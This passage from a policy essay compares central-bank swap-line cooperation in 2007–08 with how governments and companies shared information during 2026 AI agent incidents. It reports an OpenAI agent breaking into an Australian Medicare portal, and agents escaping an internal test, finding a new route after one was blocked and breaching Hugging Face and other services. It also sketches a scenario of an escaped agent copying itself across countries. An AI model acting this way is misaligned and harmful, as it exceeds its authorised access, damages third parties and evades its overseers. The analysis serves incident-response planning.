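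Personal ties probably also had little effect on the choice of partners. Different friendships might have changed the answer to one or two of the 21 known requests. India's is the most likely, and it would perhaps have received a line in Brazil's place or as a fifth emerging market. Mexico would probably have received a line under another governor, and the other rich countries had strong claims regardless of personal ties.

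Personal ties could not have made the ECB accept a swap before it was ready to admit that its banks needed dollars, or given Britain a line before King wanted one. Even a close friendship between Bernanke and Oddsson could not have made Iceland a safe borrower.

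## How information crossed borders in the AI incidents of 2026

When Jean-Claude Trichet wanted dollars in May 2010, he knew whom to phone. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested whether the governments and companies that would have to handle an AI crisis also know whom to phone. In June an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers without step-by-step human direction, broke into an Australian government data portal. In July other agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which had not intended either break-in. The Australian government learned of the June break-in 83 days after it happened, through an email inbox for tips from the public.

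### Who was already in contact

Governments and the bodies they have set up to study AI safety meet in a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator.

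The network's new name describes its work better. When members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just finished their first joint guidance, which advises outside evaluators on how to choose tests, get a model to show what it can do and make results comparable. Britain's AI Security Institute describes the meeting in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian institute had written about how much of their methods evaluators should reveal, and the French one about what to test first when time and money are short. The staff of these institutes therefore know one another and share a technical vocabulary. But the network's published work is about testing models, and neither account describes a way for one member to warn the others of an emergency.

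China does not belong to the network. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China as moving apart in the middle of the year. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that the two countries began a dialogue on AI only in September, around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House. The newsletter also describes a missed chance for contact between companies, when OpenAI and its rival Anthropic nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

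Agreements between governments and companies are looser than a swap contract. Britain's July 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI is non-binding, according to a briefing from Australia's Department of Finance. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected agencies and companies use a model that Anthropic has not released to the public. Australia's place in the program became public on 4 June 2026, according to Libatique's *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release*. Australia therefore had a working arrangement with one leading AI company two weeks before another company's agent got into its systems.

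There is plenty of informal contact too. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people from AI companies, governments, universities and safety organizations met in Seoul on 6 July, 17 days after the Australian break-in. If an OpenAI researcher had met an Australian official there, the researcher probably could not have given a warning, because OpenAI had apparently not yet found the breach.

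### The Medicare portal: 92 days

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance, and the agency Services Australia runs the portal that publishes its statistics. The best record of what happened is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them by date.

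| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness OpenAI described is real | 88 |
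| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have all heard | 92 |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Nobody at the company seems to have noticed the break-in when it happened. The security team found it later, while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (quoted in Information Age).

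The fairest way to count OpenAI's delay is therefore from 12 August, because it could not have reported the incident before discovering it. At least 29 more days passed before it wrote to anyone in Australia. Checking what the agent had read would have taken some of that time, and the email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records. But a company can send a short warning before finishing its checks.

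OpenAI then chose a poor channel. At 2.42 on a Thursday morning, Australian time, it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Nobody read it until the next afternoon, and staff began to check it properly after the weekend.

The Australian government caused the rest of the delay. Services Australia's technical staff confirmed the flaw, fixed it and told their managers, as they would with any reported flaw. The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found that the official procedures work well for malicious hackers, but that nobody had designed them for an event like this one. Officials were unsure whether it was new, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. PM&C serves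 the prime minister, so it had some reason to be gentle with the government. But it blamed both the government and OpenAI, and called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate.

Australia's own AI Safety Institute, a member of the international network, was among the last to hear. OpenAI had no duty to email the institute first, but the institute's staff would have been more likely than a general security team to see immediately why the email mattered.

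Once the leaders knew about the breach, they had no trouble reaching each other directly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed, and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. He said publicly that disclosure had taken "way too long", according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Neither man had used their direct contact to give a warning. OpenAI's security team sent the notice, and whether Altman knew about it at the time is not on record.

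The emails also show that Australian government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The six central banks that made a joint announcement in September 2008 had agreed on what to say and when. OpenAI and the Australian government had no such understanding, although the matter was much smaller.

Albanese later called the direct effects minor, so the case is a mild test. The delays could have been shorter if OpenAI had found something alarming. But nobody could be sure how serious the breach was until the two sides had compared what they knew, and Hollingworth reported that it might have affected three other government systems.

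### Hugging Face: 17 days at most

The break-in at Hugging Face became public much faster. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents overloaded one of the company's internal systems and caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the damage and blocked the route they had used. According to its technical report, the agents later found another way out and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* by the law firm Sparke Helmore. The break-in began after the outage, so the announcement came at most 17 days after it started.

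Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI had traced some of the login credentials its agents had used, and it contacted Hugging Face to ask it to cancel them. It learned that Hugging Face had already done so, because someone had used them to attack the company. Until that conversation, Hugging Face apparently didn't know who the intruder was. OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped, but not everything they had done.

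Hugging Face's later reconstruction shows how much can happen in the meantime. *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (The News International, 2026) reports that the attack lasted four and a half days, during which the agents took about 17,600 separate actions without any human involvement, or about one every 22 seconds. In December 2007 the ECB, which is used to urgent business, took longer than four and a half days to go from requesting dollars to a public announcement.

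The first announcement was also incomplete. About a week later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also got into accounts at other services, according to *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (Moon, 2026). In total, there were four accounts at four services. A full report followed in late August. In *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, Washenko (2026) welcomed the openness but wrote that real trust in the company's people would be better.

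The main reason for the difference between 17 days and 83 is probably that Hugging Face had noticed the attack. It could have gone public itself, so OpenAI had little to gain from waiting. Services Australia had noticed nothing and depended entirely on OpenAI's willingness to tell it, as any victim does when it fails to detect an attack and only the company responsible knows.

On 28 July, the security team at Britain's AISI saw unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken action against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It was watching its systems as the test ran, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going through old records. AISI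 also has no customers or investors to lose, so its speed is not a fair standard for a company's willingness to publish, but it does show that a week is enough time to write a first account.

### How fast governments reacted to public news

Australian officials responded quickly when a company published its news. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on 7 April, and Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), published advice on such models two days later. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, ASD (2026) told Australian organizations about the risks of agents that could break into other people's systems. One of OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government system five weeks before that notice, and the agency evidently did not know about it.

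ASD learned of both matters at about the same time as any newspaper reader could have. That is fast enough for general advice, but it would be too slow if the government had to disconnect a hospital or a power company during an attack.

### Duties to report

A company whose agent breaks into a foreign system may have to report it to several authorities or to none. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, gives AI developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to state officials. Both laws mainly concern severe harm, which the Medicare breach did not cause. If a company's agent harms another country, neither law requires the company to tell that country's government.

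The European Commission has had to ask questions after the fact. In October 2026 The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission wanted to know how OpenAI and Anthropic test and contain their models. Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents by then. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. Some lawyers doubt that it has the power to, because the AI Act exempts research. If they are right, the gap is important, because the agents at Hugging Face escaped from an internal test and the one in the Medicare portal was also internal. A law that covers only products on the market would have missed both.

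On 10 November, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not rapidly notify it of cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the PM&C review. The recommendations call only for officials to consider a reporting duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), and include no deadline for companies and no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

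The review also suggests a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. This could work against the reporting duty. A company that reported a breach the victim had not noticed would be giving prosecutors evidence against itself, so it might keep quiet unless the penalty for silence were larger than the penalty for the breach.

Alongside the law, PM&C recommends secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies, and closer work with OpenAI's taskforce for Australia. It also wants the companies to do more research and training in the country, because that would give the government more leverage over them. An Australian official who had spent six months at OpenAI would know whom to ask about a strange email. But staff exchanges would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner, and finding it took more than half of the 92 days.

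### Older networks take on AI

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, have already used their existing network to address AI. Cyber Daily reports that they jointly warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. They advised organizations to install updates faster, replace old systems and rehearse their response to a breach. The agencies had worked together for decades, so they could agree on a text without creating a new body. However, issuing a joint public warning is easier than telling each other about an embarrassing incident, and in AI the companies hold the information about such incidents.

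The G7 Cyber Expert Group is a similar forum for officials from the finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors of seven rich countries. In April 2024 it rehearsed a response to a large cross-border cyberattack, and in 2025 it issued a statement on AI and cybersecurity. So financial officials had practised talking to each other about an attack before AI agents started breaking into systems by themselves.

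In the clearest example from 2026, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority warned the banks and insurers it oversees that they were not managing their use of AI well enough, according to Libatique. It gave the warning some months before June. This is evidence that a financial authority took the risk seriously, but not that several countries acted together. Neither of the summer's incidents hit a bank, so they gave central bankers no reason to use their contacts.

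### The Manchester Compact

Britain has made the most ambitious proposal since the incidents. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he set out what he calls the Manchester Compact, which would commit governments to keeping humans able to intervene in AI systems, to incident reporting and to independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). He wants this agreement to come before a British law on AI (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

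The G20's one clear advantage over the network of institutes is that China is a member, but the G20 is slow. Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) dates the summit to 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after Burnham's speech. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting whose headline refers to a "coalition of the willing", lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. A smaller group could agree sooner, but it would be of limited use without the United States and China, where the most capable models come from.

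The promise to report incidents is the part most relevant to the summer's events, but its value depends on details Burnham has not yet settled. OpenAI did report the Medicare breach, and a general promise would have allowed everything it did, including the delay and the choice of inbox.

A deadline in the compact would have changed more. If companies had 72 hours to report from the day they recorded an incident, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Requiring it to write to an office staffed day and night by people who knew which officials to wake would also have avoided most of the nine-day delay in Canberra. Neither change would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because a company can't report a breach that nobody has found.

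## What the swap lines suggest for an international AI crisis

After a warning, governments and companies would still have to agree on what to do, as the Fed and its partners did in 2007 and 2008. Central bankers had several advantages that the people handling an AI crisis would mostly lack.

| Condition | Dollar swap lines, 2007–08 | An AI crisis in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A ready instrument | The 2001 contract with the ECB | Voluntary reporting and informal contacts |
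| Officials with authority to use it | The FOMC, and from September 2008 three of its members | Split between company executives, cyber agencies, police and ministers |
| A shared diagnosis | Everyone could see that dollars were scarce, but not why | No agreed point at which an incident becomes a crisis |
| Aligned interests | Defaults by European banks would have hurt American markets | Strong among allies, doubtful among rivals |
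| Confidentiality | Six central banks kept a plan secret in September 2008 | Many more people would know, and victims need to be told |
| Few participants | Two central banks for each line | Developers, cloud companies, victims and several agencies in each country |
| Long careers in one profession | Common, though William Dudley was a newcomer | Rare; the network of AI institutes is two years old |

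The biggest difference between 2008 and an AI crisis is probably the instrument available to respond. European banks needed dollars, the Fed could create them, and a short contract was enough to move them. In an AI crisis, people would need a warning, technical details, access to computers and someone able to stop the system. A company whose model runs only on its own servers comes closest to the Fed's position, because it can cut off every agent that depends on those servers. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it.

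Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe how officials coped with both situations. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, to launch cyberattacks. In the second half, the organizers introduced an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The officials then lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

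Secrecy would also have different effects in an AI crisis. A leak in September 2008 could have frightened lenders to Japanese or British banks, but people whose computers are at risk can protect themselves only if they know about the threat. A few hours of silence may be useful while engineers fix a flaw that other attackers could exploit. Keeping the threat secret for longer would mostly protect reputations.

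Some Fed staff had worked there long enough to have seen banks fail. According to the Federal Reserve transcript of the FOMC's call on 6 December 2007, Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed introduced his colleague Bob Hankins as a "battle-scarred veteran", one of the few who had ever had to call in loans to major banks. The closest equivalents in AI are the engineers and officials who dealt with the break-ins of summer 2026, and most of them have dealt with only one break-in.

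### Chatham House's reading of 2008

Central banks did not have all these advantages at the start. This matters for the most detailed attempt to apply the lessons of 2008 to AI, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). The paper, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, compares the financial crisis with the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic.

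Chatham House thinks the 2008 response succeeded because four conditions held. All the major economies were suffering, so all had a reason to cooperate. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed. Officials understood how trouble spread from one bank to another. Emergency powers let a small number of them act without the usual vetoes.

This describes October 2008 much better than 2007. When the Fed opened its first lines, European banks had a much worse dollar shortage than American banks, and ECB officials were anxious to hide it. The Fed's staff were unsure what to do. Brian Madigan, who presented the options to the FOMC in December 2007, said that choosing any of them, "or none", might be reasonable. Bernanke, Trichet and King disagreed about what had caused the crisis and how to resolve it. Authority was also dispersed, since the full committee had to vote and its doubts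 had already changed the plan.

Only the institutions were clearly in place, and they had been there throughout the four-month delay. The Fed and the ECB agreed because they found a measure that each could accept for its own reasons. This is fairly encouraging for AI because it suggests that governments can act together before they agree on who or what caused the trouble.

Chatham House mainly asks why some crises lead to lasting rules, such as the bank capital standards that followed 2008, so its conditions may suit that question better than emergency lending. But three cases, each explained after the fact, can't show which conditions are necessary.

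The pandemic is its example of failure, because governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization had little power to coordinate them. Yet in March 2020 the Fed made its standing swap lines cheaper and reopened nine others within four days. This narrow arrangement, which officials had prepared years earlier, worked well even though the rest of the response went badly.

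Officials still need to share some diagnosis, if only that there is an emergency. In the European exercises, they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because they had no agreed threshold. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, similarly finds that laws and company safety frameworks now refer to "loss of control" of AI, but that policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of the term. In 2007 the FOMC could at least see that the gap between two interest rates had widened.

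### When the other side is a rival

In the conclusion of *Bankers' Trust*, Sahasrabuddhe suggests that personal trust might also matter in other fields that meet three conditions: national bodies make decisions that affect foreigners, the subject is highly technical, and crises are too uncertain and too fast for ordinary procedures. She names climate policy and nuclear weapons as candidates, and an AI crisis would also fit these conditions.

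But she warns that interests conflict more sharply in security matters than among central banks. Friendship may then matter less than costly signals, which are actions a government would be unlikely to take if it were bluffing. For example, letting foreign experts inspect a data centre is much better evidence of good faith than a friendly phone call, because the inspection gives away secrets.

Her one example from a war involves allies. In early 2022 Western governments wanted to impose sanctions on Russia quickly, but the US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, was still studying the details. The president of the European Commission asked Mario Draghi, Italy's prime minister, to settle them with Yellen. Draghi and Yellen, who had previously run the ECB and the Fed, reached agreement by that evening. Their acquaintance may have saved a few hours, but both governments already wanted the sanctions.

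Rival countries might have reasons not to help each other in an AI crisis. Suppose an agent built by an American company is damaging American and European computers but has barely affected China's. Chinese officials might gain by waiting, since the damage would weaken a competitor and they could study how the agent worked. If the positions were reversed, American officials might delay a warning to China for the same reasons. A country that received even a sincere warning might suspect the sender of releasing the agent on purpose.

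Rivals can still make a narrow agreement if they have just one interest in common. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis because both wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, though they agreed on little else. China also takes the danger of runaway AI seriously, at least on paper. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, recognizes loss of control as a threat in its safety framework, and that it called for more consensus on dealing with the threat together in the framework's 2025 update.

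Beijing can call for consensus without committing to anything, so the call doesn't show what it would do in an emergency. But an agreement to warn each other about an AI system that is spreading without human direction wouldn't require either side to reveal how its models work, so rivals could plausibly accept it. They are far less likely to accept joint inspections or to rely on each other to shut a system down.

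### What companies know and may tell each other

Governments also depend on private companies for facts because, as Chatham House points out, the companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. In the European exercises, officials had to rely on the developer's own, possibly biased, account of its model's risks.

The Fed knew little about European banks in 2007, but it could leave assessing them to their own central banks. Governments could divide the work in a similar way during an AI crisis. The US government would question an American developer, check its answers and vouch for them to other countries.

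However, the arrangement would be weaker than a swap line. A central bank that misjudged its borrowers had to cover the loss, whereas a government that passed on a developer's mistaken account would owe its partners nothing, so they would have less reason to rely on it.

Companies would also have to talk to one another, which competition law makes harder for them than it was for central bankers, who are not business rivals. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in California.

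Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports the plaintiffs' argument that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition are giving customers less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for an exemption from the law.

Whether or not the suit succeeds, it suggests that AI companies could not safely copy the Basel dinners. The plaintiffs relied on the executives' public statements. If several companies delayed their models after a private dinner, that would look much worse.

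But the suit concerns the pace of development, and most emergency messages have nothing to do with that. If OpenAI told Google that an agent was using a certain list of stolen passwords, the warning would not make anyone's subscription less valuable. The legal risk is greater if several companies agree to switch off similar products for a week. Amodei had asked the government only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies need not wait for one.

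Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter saying in advance whether it would challenge a plan. It could hardly write one during an emergency, so companies would have to ask beforehand. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about an exemption suggests.

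Even so, companies have little official guidance. CEI, a free-market research group, notes that US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them, though they have begun consulting on new ones. Lawfare, a legal publication, suggests that Congress could protect safety work as it has protected companies that share information about cyberattacks.

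A broad antitrust exemption has powerful opponents. Some senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

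Their suspicion is reasonable, since one of the Chamber's experts recalled that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. Written guidance that clearly allows emergency warnings would meet most of the need without giving the companies a wider licence. For a temporary shutdown, a government order would be safer than a private agreement, because each company would be obeying the government rather than honouring an agreement with its rivals.

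### The first 72 hours

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test on a Friday evening. It steals passwords and copies itself onto computers in the United States, Britain and India. It relies partly on the company's servers and partly on an open-weight model that it has installed on the computers it controls, so the company can weaken it but can't stop it alone. If it starts on 100 computers and their number doubles every six hours, the number after t hours is:

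N = 100 × 2^(t/6)

That makes 1,600 computers after one day, 25,600 after two and about 410,000 after three. A real agent would slow down as it ran out of easy targets, but the assumed pace is not extreme. WannaCry, a program that locked people's files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day.

| By hour | What must happen | Could acquaintance speed it up? | What must exist beforehand |
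|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Someone notices the activity and suspects an AI agent | Hardly | Monitoring |
| 6 | The company and the three countries' cyber agencies reach one another | Yes, a great deal | Contact points with staff on duty day and night |
| 8 | The company cuts the agent off from its servers | No | An employee with authority to do it at once |
| 12 | They exchange samples of the agent's code and lists of stolen passwords | Yes, because people are franker with someone they trust | A signed agreement on who may see and use the data |
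| 18 | The governments agree that this is an emergency and who will lead | Somewhat | An agreed threshold |
| 24 | Other AI and cloud companies search their systems and suspend similar agents | The search, yes; the suspension, no | Guidance on competition law, or power to order a suspension |
| 36 | All three countries disconnect the affected computers together | Only the timing | Legal power to do so in each country |
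| 48 | The governments publish the same instructions | Yes | A draft text |
| 72 | Investigators check the company's records and look for remaining copies | A little | A right of access, and records that the company has kept |

If a British official knows the right engineer at the company, a phone call might save six hours. If everyone then acted six hours earlier, they would have half as many computers to deal with, so a few hours would matter more here than they usually did to a central bank.

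A call between officials saves no time if the next step has to wait for legal authority. Bernanke and Trichet had a joint plan by September 2007, but the ECB didn't get a swap line until the FOMC voted in December.

The slowest country may determine how the crisis ends. There would be 6,400 affected computers at hour 36. Suppose a third of them are in India, and the United States and Britain disconnect theirs on time while India needs another day. The number in India would grow from about 2,100 to about 34,000, more than five times the earlier total for all three countries. The agent could also return to American and British computers using any passwords that still worked.

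India does not belong to the international network of AI institutes, and British and American officials might know fewer people there. The Fed could refuse India a swap line in 2008 without much danger to itself, but in this case leaving India out would put Britain and the United States at risk.

Improvisation sometimes works, as it did against WannaCry. Private companies led Britain's initial response alongside a new government cyber centre, and they shared information quickly through informal contacts. An independent researcher stopped the program that evening by buying a domain name. However, some British hospital organizations had shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them in time. An AI agent that changes its methods as people respond might not have such a simple weakness.

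### What to prepare

The record of the swap lines best supports drafting agreements in advance. In 2010 the Fed had a recent contract to copy and reopened lines over a weekend. A draft removes one cause of delay, but the parties must still be willing to use it. The 2001 contract did not prevent the delay in 2007. Chatham House recommends fixing the purpose and main duties in advance and leaving open the parts that depend on the crisis. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits certain gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led the drafting of a text years before other governments were ready to agree.

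A first agreement on AI could be a few pages long. It would need to specify who calls whom, how soon, what technical data they share and what the recipients may do with it. It should also state that a warning is not an admission of fault, because otherwise lawyers will delay the call. Governments would do better to sign such an agreement now, like a standing swap line, than to hold an unsigned draft until a crisis.

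An agreement also needs someone with the power to carry it out. Chatham House wants governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts. The Fed had a similar power in December 2007, when an emergency provision let it set up its loan auctions without public consultation. When the FOMC delegated decisions on swap lines in September 2008, it gave the delegation an expiry date, which would be a sensible safeguard for powers over AI as well.

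Regular meetings of deputies and technical staff would help with the steps in the table that depend on a quick call or a frank answer. William McDonough, president of the New York Fed, told the FOMC in 1996 that he spent about 10 percent of his time in meetings at the BIS. *Bankers' Trust* quotes him explaining that knowing people well made it easier to find what was in both sides' interest, though "it does not mean that we do them a favor."

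McDonough went further, suggesting that personal relationships could replace the old swap network without a new formal mechanism. But the Fed closed most of the network in 1998 and needed a new contract within three years. Meetings between AI officials would therefore be useful alongside a signed agreement, but a poor substitute for one.

They could also create a new inner circle. Because of the Basel dinners, some governors learned of decisions only after others had made them, and Sahasrabuddhe worries that central bankers' secrecy damages public trust. A private club that included company executives would be even harder to hold to account. It would be better to keep the meetings technical, publish the agenda and invite countries outside the present network, since an AI agent could spread through those countries' computers too.

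Exercises are inexpensive and can expose gaps that are hard to see in a written plan. Bernanke told the FOMC in December 2007 that the regional Reserve Banks had done practice runs for the loan auctions, and that this and other work had made the proposal much better. In the European exercises on AI, international negotiations were too slow for the crisis, and officials had no baseline assessment of which critical systems were exposed. But each exercise put officials from a single country in a room together. A better test of the first six hours would give a duty officer in London a problem on a Saturday night and measure how long the officer takes to reach someone who can help in San Francisco and Delhi.

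Planned succession matters because the official who knows that person in Delhi may soon change jobs. Each post should have a deputy who already attends the meetings, and departing officials should introduce their successors. This takes little effort, but the Fed's experience in 2020 suggests it is less important than a contract. No such contract exists yet for AI, so for now cooperation in a crisis depends more on personal ties.

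Building a new institution on the model of the BIS or the Financial Stability Board would take longest. The board, which coordinates financial authorities, grew out of an older forum only after the 2008 crisis struck. By then the BIS had been hosting central bankers for more than seventy years, and its members had a reason to come even in quiet years because they also discussed interest rates and markets. If an organization dealt only with AI emergencies, senior people might stop attending its meetings after two years without an emergency.

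Chatham House's more practical suggestion is to give the existing network of AI institutes a formal role in emergencies and let it organize rapid-response teams, starting among allies. Staff at the institutes already know one another and work together on testing, and that work would give them a reason to keep meeting between crises. The institutes would still need staff on duty at night, authority to pass on what companies tell them, and a way to reach nonmember countries. Chatham House would also extend the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to cover AI-driven trouble in financial markets. This seems sensible because the officials who would have to act already work together through the Board.
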